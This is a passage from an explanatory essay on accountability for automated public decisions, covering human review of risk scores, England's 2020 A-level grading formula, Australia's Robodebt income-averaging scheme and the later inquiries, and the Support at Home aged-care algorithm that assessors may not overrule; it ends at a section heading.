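Human review is therefore most likely to help when the reviewer is already good at the task and has information the tool lacks. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city seem to have met both conditions. A Utah judge who sees only a short police affidavit and a criminal record has less to add. A hearing at which a lawyer can explain that the defendant missed a court date because of a hospital appointment might improve accuracy more than another written caution. Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight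 works, and submit it to public review, before they adopt a tool. Dane County shows that this is feasible, since it needed only the last digit of each case number to set up a fair test.

### What changes with stronger models

Most of this evidence concerns points tables. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested a large language model in place of the judge, and it did worse than the judge. That was in 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how the much more capable models of 2026 would do.

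If newer models predict better than most judges, the experiments suggest that a routine human check will lower accuracy more often than raise it. Models that can read the affidavit as well as count convictions will also reduce the reviewer's advantage. Their mistakes may be rarer and better explained, which would make them harder to catch. A judge who has seen a model give sound advice 200 times in a row has little reason to examine the next case closely. These are inferences from older tools, and someone should test them on judges before a court system relies on them.

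The conflict between measures of fairness will remain even with a better model. Suppose a new model is correct for 90 per cent of the people it flags and misses only 10 per cent of future arrests. With the same base rates as before, the false positive rates fall from 40 and 17 per cent to 10 and about 4 per cent. Far fewer harmless people are flagged, which is a strong reason to prefer the new model. But a harmless person in the first group is still 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as one in the second, the same ratio as before.

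Language models could also weaken the safeguard in *Loomis*. The justices wanted judges to give independent reasons for a sentence, assuming that writing them down requires some thought. A judge can now ask a model for a recommendation and then for three paragraphs of reasons that do not mention the recommendation. An appeals court would find it very hard to tell those paragraphs from the judge's own reasoning.

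## England's 2020 exam grades and the government that blamed its algorithm

Covid-19 closed England's schools in March 2020, and a statistical formula replaced the exams. It first affected 18-year-olds awaiting their A-level results, which run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Schools could not replace the grades their pupils received on 13 August, whereas an American judge can ignore a risk score. Universities usually offer places on condition that an applicant gets particular grades.

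### What the minister asked for

In the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Roger Taylor, the chair of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, told MPs that its first choice had been to hold exams with pupils sitting further apart, its second to delay them, and its third to calculate grades. He said that the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, then cancelled the exams without consulting Ofqual again.

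On 31 March, Williamson formally instructed Ofqual in *Direction under s 129(6) of the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act* (2020) to base results on teachers' judgements and other evidence, and to ensure as far as possible that the distribution of grades "follows a similar profile to that in previous years". Appeals were to focus on whether the process had used the right data and followed its own rules. Ofqual had a legal duty to "have regard to" this policy, but Taylor said it could have refused. Ofqual (2020) accepted the direction in a letter of 15 April.

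There were good reasons not to use teachers' grades unadjusted. Taylor asked MPs to imagine 1,000 pupils who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. A teacher could reasonably predict an A for each of them, yet in a normal year about 200 would have a bad day and get a B. Ofqual calculated in its technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), that teachers' grades would have raised the share of A* grades from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in one year. Some schools were also more generous than others, so pupils with cautious teachers would have lost out.

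### How the formula set a grade

The model was a fixed formula that used tables of past results, and a patient clerk could have worked through it. Teachers gave each pupil a grade and also ranked everyone taking the subject. In all but small groups, the model ignored the teachers' grades and used only the ranking. For each grade, it predicted what share of the school's pupils should reach that grade or better:

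predicted share = c + r × (q − p)

Here c is the share of the school's pupils who reached the grade in recent years. The terms q and p adjust for how able this year's group is, judged by GCSEs, the exams pupils take at 16. The term q is the rate at which pupils across the country with the same GCSE results as this year's group would reach the grade, and p is the rate for those with the same results as the school's earlier pupils. The weight r is the proportion of pupils whose GCSE results are on record.

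Suppose a school has entered 60 pupils for a subject over three years, all with GCSE results just above the middle, and none got an A*. This year it has 20 pupils, 19 with similar GCSE results and one with outstanding results. Her teachers rank her first and give her an A*. In the example subject in Ofqual's technical report, 36.1 per cent of pupils in the top tenth at GCSE got an A*, compared with 0.5 per cent of those just above the middle. If every pupil's GCSE results are on record, r is 1.

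| | One outstanding pupil | Two outstanding pupils |
|---|---|---|
| School's past share of A* (c) | 0% | 0% |
| National rate for this year's group (q) | (19 × 0.5 + 36.1)/20 = 2.28% | (18 × 0.5 + 2 × 36.1)/20 = 4.06% |
| National rate for past pupils (p) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Predicted share | 1.78% | 3.56% |
| A* grades among 20 pupils | 0.36, rounded to 0 | 0.71, rounded to 1 |

She gets an A at best, unless a final national adjustment of the grade boundaries raises her grade. If a classmate had equally good GCSEs, the school would get one A* and she would receive it, although she would know no more about the subject.

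The formula could be just as arbitrary for the lowest-ranked pupils. In Ofqual's worked example, the pupil ranked last out of 35 fails, whatever grade the teachers gave, because a few pupils at the school had failed in earlier years.

When Ofqual tested the model on 2019 results, it came within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, excluding very small entries. It predicted the exact grade only about 60 per cent of the time, according to *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (Halfon, 2020), a letter to Williamson from the chair of the Education Committee. Ofqual compared its figures with the ordinary inconsistency of exam marking. But it ran its tests on the assumption that teachers had ranked everyone correctly, and a pupil who sits an exam can at least influence the result on the day.

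### Small classes and private schools

A school's past results in a subject mean little if only a handful of pupils have taken it. Ofqual therefore gave weight to teachers' grades where the group size, averaged over 2020 and earlier years, was below about 15, and relied on them entirely for the smallest groups. Because teachers' grades tended to be generous, pupils in small groups did well. The share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction in Latin, compared with 0.4 points in maths.

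Ofqual could have offset this generosity by marking down pupils in larger groups, but it judged this unfair to them and let national results rise instead. The share of grades at A or above rose by 2.4 percentage points from 2019. At private schools, where small classes are common, it rose by 4.7 points to 48.6 per cent. At sixth-form and further education colleges, which teach large groups, it rose by 0.3 points to 20.8 per cent.

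Taylor admits in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that Ofqual knew about this problem and found no solution. He adds that private schools would have had an even bigger advantage if everyone had received their teachers' grades. That may well be right, but it was little comfort to a college student who could see that a small private class had kept its teachers' grades while her own class had not.

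The model lowered 39.1 per cent of A-level grades, about 280,000, nearly all by a single grade, and raised 2.2 per cent. MPs pointed out that it had cut the share of pupils with a C or above by 10.4 percentage points among poorer pupils and 8.3 among better-off pupils. Ofqual replied that the gaps in final results were no wider than in previous years. Both statements can be true, because a formula based on schools' past results tends to reproduce any inequality in them.

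### Four days in August

A couple of days before the results came out, the government announced that pupils could use a grade from a mock exam if it was higher. Ofqual's board had no chance to consider the idea first. Ofqual agreed rules with the education department on which mocks would count, and published them on the afternoon of Saturday 15 August. Williamson telephoned that evening to object, and by about 11pm the rules had disappeared from the website.

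The board met repeatedly over the weekend and concluded that only a switch to teachers' grades could restore order. Taylor announced the switch on Monday 17 August. Pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had built different models, also went back to teachers' grades.

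A headteacher could not correct a pupil's grade, even when it was obviously wrong. The minister had presented the grades as the work of an independent regulator, yet could reopen the rules for the whole country with a phone call.

### Who paid for it

Boris Johnson, then prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm", as Billy Camden reported in the newspaper *FE Week*, which suggests that the formula had turned into something nobody intended. But Taylor told MPs that the approach lost public confidence even where it was "operating exactly as we had intended". Williamson told the Commons on 1 September that "the independent regulator Ofqual" had put the system in place. An MP in Hansard's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020) asked whether it was really Ofqual's system or the result of Williamson's own decision.

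Sally Collier stepped down as Ofqual's chief regulator. Freddie Whittaker reported in *FE Week* that she would not attend the 2 September session at which she had been due to answer MPs' questions. Jonathan Slater, the most senior civil servant at the Department for Education, left too, and Susan Acland-Hood appeared before the Education Committee in his place on 16 September. Taylor resigned at the end of the year. Williamson remained education secretary. He had promised to trust "teachers rather than algorithms", and in February 2021 he issued the department's *Direction issued to Ofqual* (2021), which based that year's grades on teachers' assessments.

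The departures punished people but did little to explain what happened, and Collier's departure made it harder to find out. Halfon criticised both Ofqual and the department. He said Ofqual had "simply followed the ministerial direction and hoped for the best", and had raised no alarm when it appeared before MPs in June. Ministers had gone ahead even though Jon Coles, a former director general at the department, warned them in July that hundreds of thousands of results could be wrong. In November the committee was still waiting for papers that ministers had promised in September.

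### Was this agency laundering?

Blame avoidance covers any attempt to deflect blame. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a narrower wrong: using another person or a process to hide one's own responsibility. They imagine the head of a university department who wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of those who teach it. The head gives the decision to a committee of people known to oppose the subject, then tells the teachers that the committee decided.

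Their definition has five conditions, all of which must hold. The table applies them to Williamson.

| Condition | Evidence from 2020 |
|---|---|
| The person is morally responsible for the matter | He set exam policy and the aim for the grades |
| The person ensures that someone or something else helps to cause the outcome | He directed Ofqual to set a method for calculating grades |
| The person credits it with qualities such as neutrality or reliability | He called Ofqual independent and said people had believed its system to be fair and robust |
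| This obscures the person's own part in causing the outcome | He described the system as Ofqual's, though it followed his direction |
| The person therefore fails to account properly for what happened | Disputed |

The fourth condition is less certain than it looks, because the government had published the direction in April. Still, someone who heard only about Ofqual's system and a "mutant algorithm" would not have learned that a minister had asked for results like the previous year's.

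Rubel and colleagues use the fifth condition to separate laundering from honest delegation. In a second version of their story, the department head also expects the committee to abolish the subject, but appoints the committee out of a real commitment to democratic decisions. That head has to justify only the appointment. Williamson could offer the same defence, since Parliament created Ofqual partly to keep ministers from interfering with standards. But he had decided the main question himself. His direction settled what the distribution of grades should look like and how narrow appeals should be, so he had to justify those choices as well as the decision to delegate.

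Williamson gave some of that account when he answered questions in Parliament, which is more than the scheming department head did. But it was incomplete as long as he described the system as Ofqual's and his department held back the papers. There is no sign that he chose a formula in March so that he could blame it in August, but the definition does not require that. Rubel and colleagues' clearest case is Facebook, whose advertising system offered a category of users called "Jew hater". Facebook obscured its responsibility afterwards, by explaining that algorithms had created the category from what users typed. Williamson's conduct fits the definition in a similar way, but less strongly.

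The case that Ofqual shifted blame onto the algorithm is weaker. Taylor told MPs that the design was entirely Ofqual's decision, and that a better algorithm would not have been much more acceptable. But his written statement says that the blame "lies with us collectively", which makes it hard to tell who should answer for what.

### Was it a tragic choice?

Danaher replies to the charge of laundering that hiding one's responsibility is a problem only if one ought to bear it. He thinks nobody should have to bear responsibility for a tragic choice, so delegating one does not let anyone escape responsibility they ought to bear. To guard against abuse of this excuse, he relies on open discussion beforehand, including about whether the benefits of delegation outweigh its drawbacks.

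The conflict in 2020 was real. If all of Taylor's 1,000 pupils get an A, those who earned theirs in other years compete against inflated grades, but if only 800 do, the other 200 lose out without having sat a paper. Taylor later called the task "an unsolvable problem" in FE Week's *The interview*, because the grades had to be accurate, avoid inflation and satisfy the public. The return to teachers' grades shifted the loss to pupils whose schools had cautiously marked down their own estimates, and to the next year's applicants. This was a tragic choice by Danaher's definition, even though A grades, unlike livers, are not physically scarce.

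Not every lowered grade was tragic. Giving the outstanding pupil at the weak school an A* would have barely affected national standards, which Ofqual had already let slip to accommodate small classes. Taylor estimated that this problem affected about 0.2 per cent of grades. He said that Ofqual could not tell in advance which of them should change, and that it was exploring whether exam boards could contact likely candidates on results day to suggest an appeal. Ofqual expected to make mistakes like the pupil's A, and calling that grade tragic would excuse the failure to have someone check it first.

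A bigger difficulty for Danaher's reply is that people made the tragic choice before the program ran, as with other hand-coded formulas. The formula only calculated whose grades would fall. Williamson decided on 31 March that avoiding grade inflation mattered enough to justify adjusting individual pupils' grades, before Ofqual had chosen among the 11 or 12 models it went on to test. Ofqual then made a smaller choice of the same kind when it let pupils in small classes gain.

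The discussion beforehand was also less open than Danaher would want. Ofqual did consult widely, and 89 per cent of respondents supported its aims for standardisation, as did the teaching unions, but they gave that support before they could see whose grades would be lowered. Ofqual published the full model only on results day. The Royal Statistical Society had offered help in April, but the two could not agree on confidentiality. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics, supported the delay in publishing because it feared that early release might influence teachers' grades. Its later review, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, found that where regulators had tested public acceptability, they had focused on the process rather than its effects on individuals.

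The review recommends a clear division between whoever commissions a model, typically a minister, and the officials who develop it. Under that division, Williamson would have had to defend keeping grades in line with earlier years, and Ofqual would have had to defend its treatment of small classes and of bright pupils at weak schools.

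## Robodebt and the search for who was responsible

Australia already had something like the division of duties that Britain's statistics regulator recommended after the exam grades. The Department of Social Services was in charge of benefits policy, while the Department of Human Services paid the benefits and built the systems. Between 2015 and 2019 they ran a debt recovery scheme, nicknamed Robodebt, that demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people using a method the law did not allow. A royal commission, a public service inquiry and an anti-corruption commission have since tried to establish who was responsible.

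### How averaging created debts

In Australia, the income support a person receives depends on what she earns each fortnight. The tax office's records showed only the total an employer had paid someone over a period that could be as long as the financial year. Human Services used a computer to compare these totals with the earnings people had reported. If the two did not match, it told the person to go online and explain why. If she did not respond, or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in that period and calculated a debt from the result.

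Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. She reports everything correctly. Her employer tells the tax office that she earned A$26,000 that year. The software divides this by 26, the number of fortnights in a year, and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each one. To calculate the debt, assume a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200.

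| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | 600 − 0.5 × 800 = A$200 | 600 − 0.5 × 800 = A$200 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$400 |

She owes nothing, but the software bills her for 13 × A$400 = A$5,200. The scheme added a 10 per cent penalty, which brings the total to A$5,720. Averaging also understates her pay while she was working, but that does not help her because she claimed no benefit then.

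Income averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the royal commission, points out in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that it works particularly badly for students, because the academic year does not match the tax year.

The software's central step was a division that anyone could do on paper, though it had some extra rules for people in different circumstances. The scheme used no machine learning. In 2015 staff ran an early version by hand, and they too relied on the tax office's figures to raise a debt when someone did not reply.

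### The checks that officials removed

The royal commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, describes the older process in its overview, which appears in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Human Services used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply pay records. Officers averaged a person's income only in limited circumstances, and often with that person's agreement that the result was right.

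Robodebt was meant to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years. Working through them at the old rate would have taken more than 40 years. The scheme was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, with most of the savings coming from Robodebt. The government could save that much only if staff did very little of the work.

Recipients therefore had to do the investigating. Human Services had advised people to keep their payslips for six months, and now asked them about jobs they had held up to five years earlier. Its staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. In the 2015 trials, only about 40 per cent of people had made contact. Some of the others presumably didn't respond because they had moved house. Human Services still began sending 20,000 letters a week in September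 2016. By late January 2017 it had raised debts from averaged earnings against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had been through the online system. Some of them had logged on and confirmed that the annual total was correct, without being warned how the software would use their answer.

The debt notices did not explain how the debts had been calculated. Some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. News reports linked the scheme to several suicides.

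The government eventually refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. The scheme never produced the promised savings, partly because Human Services had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries.

Robodebt's ministers were keen to be associated with it, although Weaver thought that politicians care more about avoiding blame than claiming credit. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister shortly before the scheme went to Cabinet, said he planned to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The scheme harmed welfare recipients, whom politicians of both main parties had taught voters to suspect, so being tough on them looked popular. When the scheme ran into trouble, ministers defended it by citing official assurances that it was lawful.

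### Five years of warnings

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that averaging might be inconsistent with legislation based on actual fortnightly income, and policy staff added that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015 officials told Morrison in a briefing that the law would have to change. He signed the briefing and agreed that the departments should work on the changes. These would have required Parliament to retrospectively rewrite the rules under which people had received benefits years before, and the royal commission thought they would certainly have met opposition.

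By early March officials had prepared a proposal for Cabinet that did not mention averaging. They wrote that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how the department assessed income. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in January 2017 after weeks of news stories about false debts. Social Services got new advice from one of its lawyers, who wrote that officials could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case to support this. When the Ombudsman's office asked for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 document and said that Human Services had since changed the plan to let people correct the figures. In fact, the plan had always included this step. In April the Ombudsman reported that the debts the system raised were accurate given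 the information available, and ministers quoted his report to people who questioned the scheme.

Some recipients challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, because its members found that an average did not prove what someone had earned. The law required officials to pay due regard to such decisions, and officials who disagreed could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal. Human Services did neither, and instead recalculated the debt of the person who had won and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients had little chance of learning that the argument worked.

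In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department left it in draft and did not act on it.

Two recipients took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, who advised in September that an average could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government's own lawyers had suspected this in 2014, and the government conceded it in a declaration by the court in November 2019, when it settled the second case, *Amato*.

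### The problem of many hands

So many people took part in Robodebt that each could point to somebody else. Morrison relied on the departments' assurance that no new law was needed. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, said she had relied on a promise from Human Services not to use averaging. Staff at Human Services believed they were extending an old practice. From 2017 everyone could rely on the Ombudsman, who had relied on the departments.

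In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute in different ways to a policy, it is difficult to say that any one of them is morally responsible for it. Thompson considered two common responses and rejected both. Hierarchical responsibility assigns the blame to whoever is in charge, who may have had no way of knowing what went wrong. Collective responsibility assigns it to the whole organisation, which can leave no individual answerable.

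Thompson preferred to judge each official individually, by asking whether her act or omission helped to cause the outcome, and whether she acted freely and knew what she was doing. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that this works better in large organisations than people tend to assume, if investigators apply the tests carefully. "Who caused Robodebt?" has no single answer, so it helps to ask narrower questions that investigators can answer, such as who removed the word "averaging" from a document, or who decided not to appeal against a tribunal's decision.

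### Findings against ministers and officials

The royal commission reported in July 2023 and criticised several ministers. It found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. According to the Goulburn Post, the commission also found that Alan Tudge had used the media to discourage criticism, and that Christian Porter should at least have asked his department for its legal advice. At a press conference, Bill Shorten, a minister in the new government, read out the commission's finding that Stuart Robert had defended the debts with statistics "which he knew could not be right" (Department of Social Services, *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*).

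A sealed chapter referred other matters to investigators. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) covers 16 current and former officials. ACOSS, the national body for community welfare organisations, counted 97 breaches of the public service's code of conduct by 12 of them. SBS reported that the inquiry found no one person wholly to blame and described a chain of individual failures. That is almost exactly Thompson's problem, but the inquiry still attributed specific failures to individuals.

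The National Anti-Corruption Commission at first decided not to act on the six people referred to it. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision. This led to an investigation, and the commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct.

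One was Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services. In February 2015 he told two Social Services officials that the revised proposal would not involve averaging, and he deleted the reference to averaging from the draft. The other was Wilson, who intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

| Person | Role | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Found corrupt; retired; no referral for prosecution |
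| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Found corrupt; retired; no referral for prosecution |
| Kathryn Campbell | Head of Human Services until September 2017 | 12 breaches of the code, but beyond sanction because she had left; cleared of corruption |
| Renée Leon | Head of Human Services from September 2017 | 13 breaches of the code, but beyond sanction because she had left |
| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Cleared of corruption |
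| Annette Musolino | Chief counsel, Human Services | Cleared of corruption |
| Scott Morrison | Social services minister, later prime minister | Criticised by the royal commission; cleared of corruption |

By the time the Cabinet committee met, the two officials Withnell had misled knew that the scheme involved averaging and had come to believe it was lawful. His lie may therefore have made less difference to them than their own honest mistake did, although his deletion affected the information given to ministers. Dishonesty is a sensible test for corruption, but it doesn't identify the people who contributed most to the harm.

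### What a minister should have noticed

The two commissions disagreed most sharply about Morrison. Holmes reasoned that he had signed a briefing in February stating that the law had to change, then taken a proposal to Cabinet in March stating that it did not. In her view, running his department properly required him to ask why the two documents differed.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thought it unsurprising that Morrison did not notice. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio. The Cabinet committee sat for four to six hours at a time over several weeks, and its members worked mainly from summaries by the finance department. Department heads had signed off each proposal, and ministers treated the signature as a guarantee. Even if he had asked, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now had a better understanding of how the scheme complied with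 the law. The investigators also found that Human Services had long used averaging as a last resort, but they did not decide whether Morrison was told this at the time, as he said he was.

They distinguished ministerial responsibility from corruption. By convention, a minister answers to Parliament for a department's failings, even when the minister is not at fault. Corruption requires personal dishonesty or bad faith, and they found none. AAP reported that Morrison said afterwards that he had relied on the departments' advice and guarantees, and that these were wrong.

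This is a convincing defence against a charge of dishonesty, but a much less convincing reason for a minister not to answer for the scheme, because the convention exists for cases in which the minister did not know. The investigators' account of the Cabinet process is also rather alarming, because if a minister's question would only have produced the same wrong answer, nobody in the process was checking whether the scheme was legal.

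### Was the computer to blame?

Matthias's responsibility gap arises only when a machine's makers cannot foresee its behaviour. Robodebt's behaviour was entirely foreseeable. The software did what its designers intended, and government lawyers had described the likely error before it began operating. According to the royal commission's evidence, the failure lay with the two departments, Cabinet and the bodies that were supposed to supervise them.

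The choice was not tragic in Danaher's sense either, because no competing moral claim required the government to invent A$13,000 of income for the months when the warehouse worker had no job. People can reasonably disagree about how hard a government should chase old overpayments and how much trouble it may cause innocent people. But her earnings in a given fortnight are a matter of fact, and the law already required the government to use her actual earnings.

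Automation still mattered a great deal. Under the old process, an officer averaged someone's income only after looking for better evidence. Robodebt skipped that search, and averaging went from a shortcut for a few awkward files to the basis of most debts. An officer who telephoned the warehouse worker would have learned within minutes that she had lost her job halfway through the year, but the automated system made it easy to skip the call. Several officials nevertheless told the anti-corruption investigators that they saw no difference in principle between the old averaging and the new.

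People had created this gap in responsibility and could have closed it. The investigators thought it very likely that competent independent legal advice in 2015 would have stopped the scheme unless Parliament changed the law. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them to address this weakness. It recommended that proposals to Cabinet state whether they need new legislation and include any legal advice on the question, and that tribunals publish first-level social security decisions that involve important points of law. It also recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear route to a review, and let independent experts examine the rules.

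The last of these would have been especially useful here, since an accountant who read Robodebt's rules could have spotted the error in an afternoon. By February 2026 the government had adopted the changes to Cabinet proposals. It is still planning its wider reform of the law on automated decisions, and meanwhile it has introduced an aged-care tool whose results assessors are not allowed to overrule.

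### Findings without punishment

The government settled a class action in November 2020 and agreed to pay A$112 million in interest on top of the refunds. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021. He wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they knew the scheme was unlawful. He added that a mistake is usually a more likely explanation than a conspiracy.

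The royal commission then uncovered much more about what officials had known. It said there appeared to be elements of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that involves the deliberate misuse of official power. The claimants appealed in 2024, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. The Federal Court approved the new settlement on 23 June 2026. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered, which makes an average of A$3,800 each. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the claimants' lawyers expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. People who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

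The state has therefore accepted liability, though the money comes from taxpayers, not from anyone who designed or defended the scheme. Individuals have faced much lighter consequences. Four serving officials received penalties such as fines, demotions and reprimands, but the public service had no power to punish people who had left. Prosecutors will not consider the cases of the two officials found corrupt, because the investigators judged that there was not enough admissible evidence for a criminal trial.

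Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, lost A$11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan. In Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026), she called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". The independent MP Andrew Wilkie (2026), who had warned about the scheme in 2016, called the corruption findings a "rare moment of accountability" but thought many people would struggle to reconcile them with the harm.

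Both reactions are reasonable. Officials had to answer for the scheme in public, though few faced consequences. The royal commission questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours and gave the public a far fuller explanation than England got for its exam grades. Its findings also helped the claimants reopen a settlement that had given them much less than the new one.

Finding out what happened can also make it harder to punish the people responsible. The anti-corruption commission learned what had happened in 2015 and 2017 partly because it could compel witnesses to answer, but prosecutors cannot use key admissions from its hearings in a criminal trial. A government that wants to know how a scheme like Robodebt came about may therefore have to accept a lower chance of convicting those involved. For a failure involving this many people, the explanation is probably worth more than the convictions.

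Letting officials escape discipline by leaving is harder to defend. Campbell and Leon ran Human Services for almost all of the scheme and broke the code 25 times between them, yet the only formal consequence was a duty to disclose the findings if they sought public service work again. Junior staff who stayed in their jobs had more to lose. The royal commission recommended changing the law to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former officials, including agency heads.

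## Australian aged care and the algorithm that assessors may not overrule

The Australian government launched Support at Home on 1 November 2025, a little over two years after the Robodebt royal commission reported. The programme pays for services such as help with showering and dressing, so that older people can stay out of residential care. One algorithm sets each person's funding and another sets their place in the queue. The assessor who interviewed the person may not change either result, even if it looks wrong.

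### From an interview to a place in the queue

The Integrated Assessment Tool is a digital questionnaire about a person's physical, mental and social needs. An assessor fills it in during an interview, in person or by telephone, and can add any of 11 standard clinical tests. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an official told a Senate hearing that this can take three hours for someone with complex needs. The assessor then runs the algorithm, which assigns the person to one of eight funding levels or classifies them as ineligible.

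According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a collection of internal papers, the funding algorithm has three layers. The first covers what the person can do unaided, the second covers how well their needs are already being met, and the third adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of people with similar abilities and help. The first two layers are hand-coded rules published in the Aged Care Rules 2025. The third consists of regression equations, with weights that statisticians estimate from data, and the Rules do not include these equations.

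Suppose a man with dementia walks well and is physically able to shower and dress himself, but may not notice that the water is scalding. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to a Senate committee, warns that the algorithm can treat such a person as independent. His mobility steers him towards a low funding level before the algorithm takes his dementia into account.

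A points table sets his priority:

| Circumstance | Points available | The bus driver, living with his wife | The bus driver, after his wife dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cognitive impairment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Urgent need for home support | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Homeless or at risk of it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lives in a small rural town or remote area and has waited over six months | 1 | 0 | 0 |
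| Total | | 3 (medium) | 4 (high) |

A medium rating means an estimated wait of six to seven months. An urgent rating means a wait of no more than a month, but it requires 5 points. Someone who lives in a city, is not Indigenous and has a secure home can score at most 4, even if they live alone with dementia and need help immediately. Unsurprisingly, only 129 of the 131,366 people in the queue at the end of 2025 had an urgent rating. In June 2026 the government gave 5 points to anyone with motor neurone disease, but it did not change the scoring for anyone else.

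### How the department built and tested the tool

Work on the tool began in 2020. In 2022 Flinders University oversaw a small trial in which actors played older people. From April 2023 the department ran a three-month national trial that produced 22,002 assessments.

The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the data from the national trial, mainly to consider whether the data were suitable for building a classification that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024-25. Its reviewers thought it wise to run such a system for a while before letting it determine anyone's funding. They said they had not examined whether it would work well enough to replace the human decision-maker. They understood that the department would do substantial further testing, and that the results would influence how far a person kept the final say.

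The reviewers also noticed that assessors had seldom used the cognitive tests in the first half of the trial, before the department reminded them how important the tests were. Critics now complain that the finished tool underrates dementia, though nobody has shown that the missing tests are the reason.

In October 2025 the department prepared an answer for assessors who might ask how it knew the algorithm would get the right result without their judgement. The answer cited the 22,000 assessments but left out Taylor Fry's caveat. The department has since pointed to more than 200,000 further assessments from 2024-25, which it used to adjust the algorithm. But officials confirmed to senators that the version now in use had no live trial before its launch, according to *Coalition puts the care back into aged care*, a press release from the Nationals, an opposition party. Assessors in the 2022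 trial could also override the tool, so that trial could not show how well it would work once they lost this power.

### How assessors lost the override

Officials told the Senate hearing that the government decided in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget to remove the override. When senators asked who had made the decision, an official replied only that it was "made by government".

Assessors seem to have learned of it very late. A May 2025 workforce guide, published about a year after that budget, still allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's results, according to HelloCare (2025), an aged-care news site. The software had buttons for doing so. On 31 October 2025, the day before Support at Home began, the department published a new manual, and officials phoned the organisations that employ assessors to explain it. Their script presented the change as a clarification. Assessors could still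 override the tool to recommend residential care or short-term help, such as end-of-life care, but they had to accept its result for ongoing support at home.

The software still had an override button, which prompts anyone who uses it to give a reason. The department said it would monitor how often assessors used the button and raise any misuse with their employers as part of managing the employers' contracts. Those contracts are worth A$1.5 billion over five years, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

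In law, a person still makes the decision. An "assessment delegate" approves the funding level but must follow the Rules, which prescribe the algorithm's result. At the hearing, independent senator David Pocock asked what the point of the delegate was. Julia Atkinson, an official, called the delegate a "check and balance" who makes sure assessors have filled in the tool properly. She said "the decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm" and to confirm that the answers describe the person accurately. Assessors can also type notes into free-text boxes, which help them write a support plan but do not affect funding or priority.

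In February 2026 the aged care minister, Sam Rae, told Parliament that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input", as HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) reports. This is literally true, because assessors still supply the input, but they no longer decide the outcome, which they used to do.

### The case for removing it

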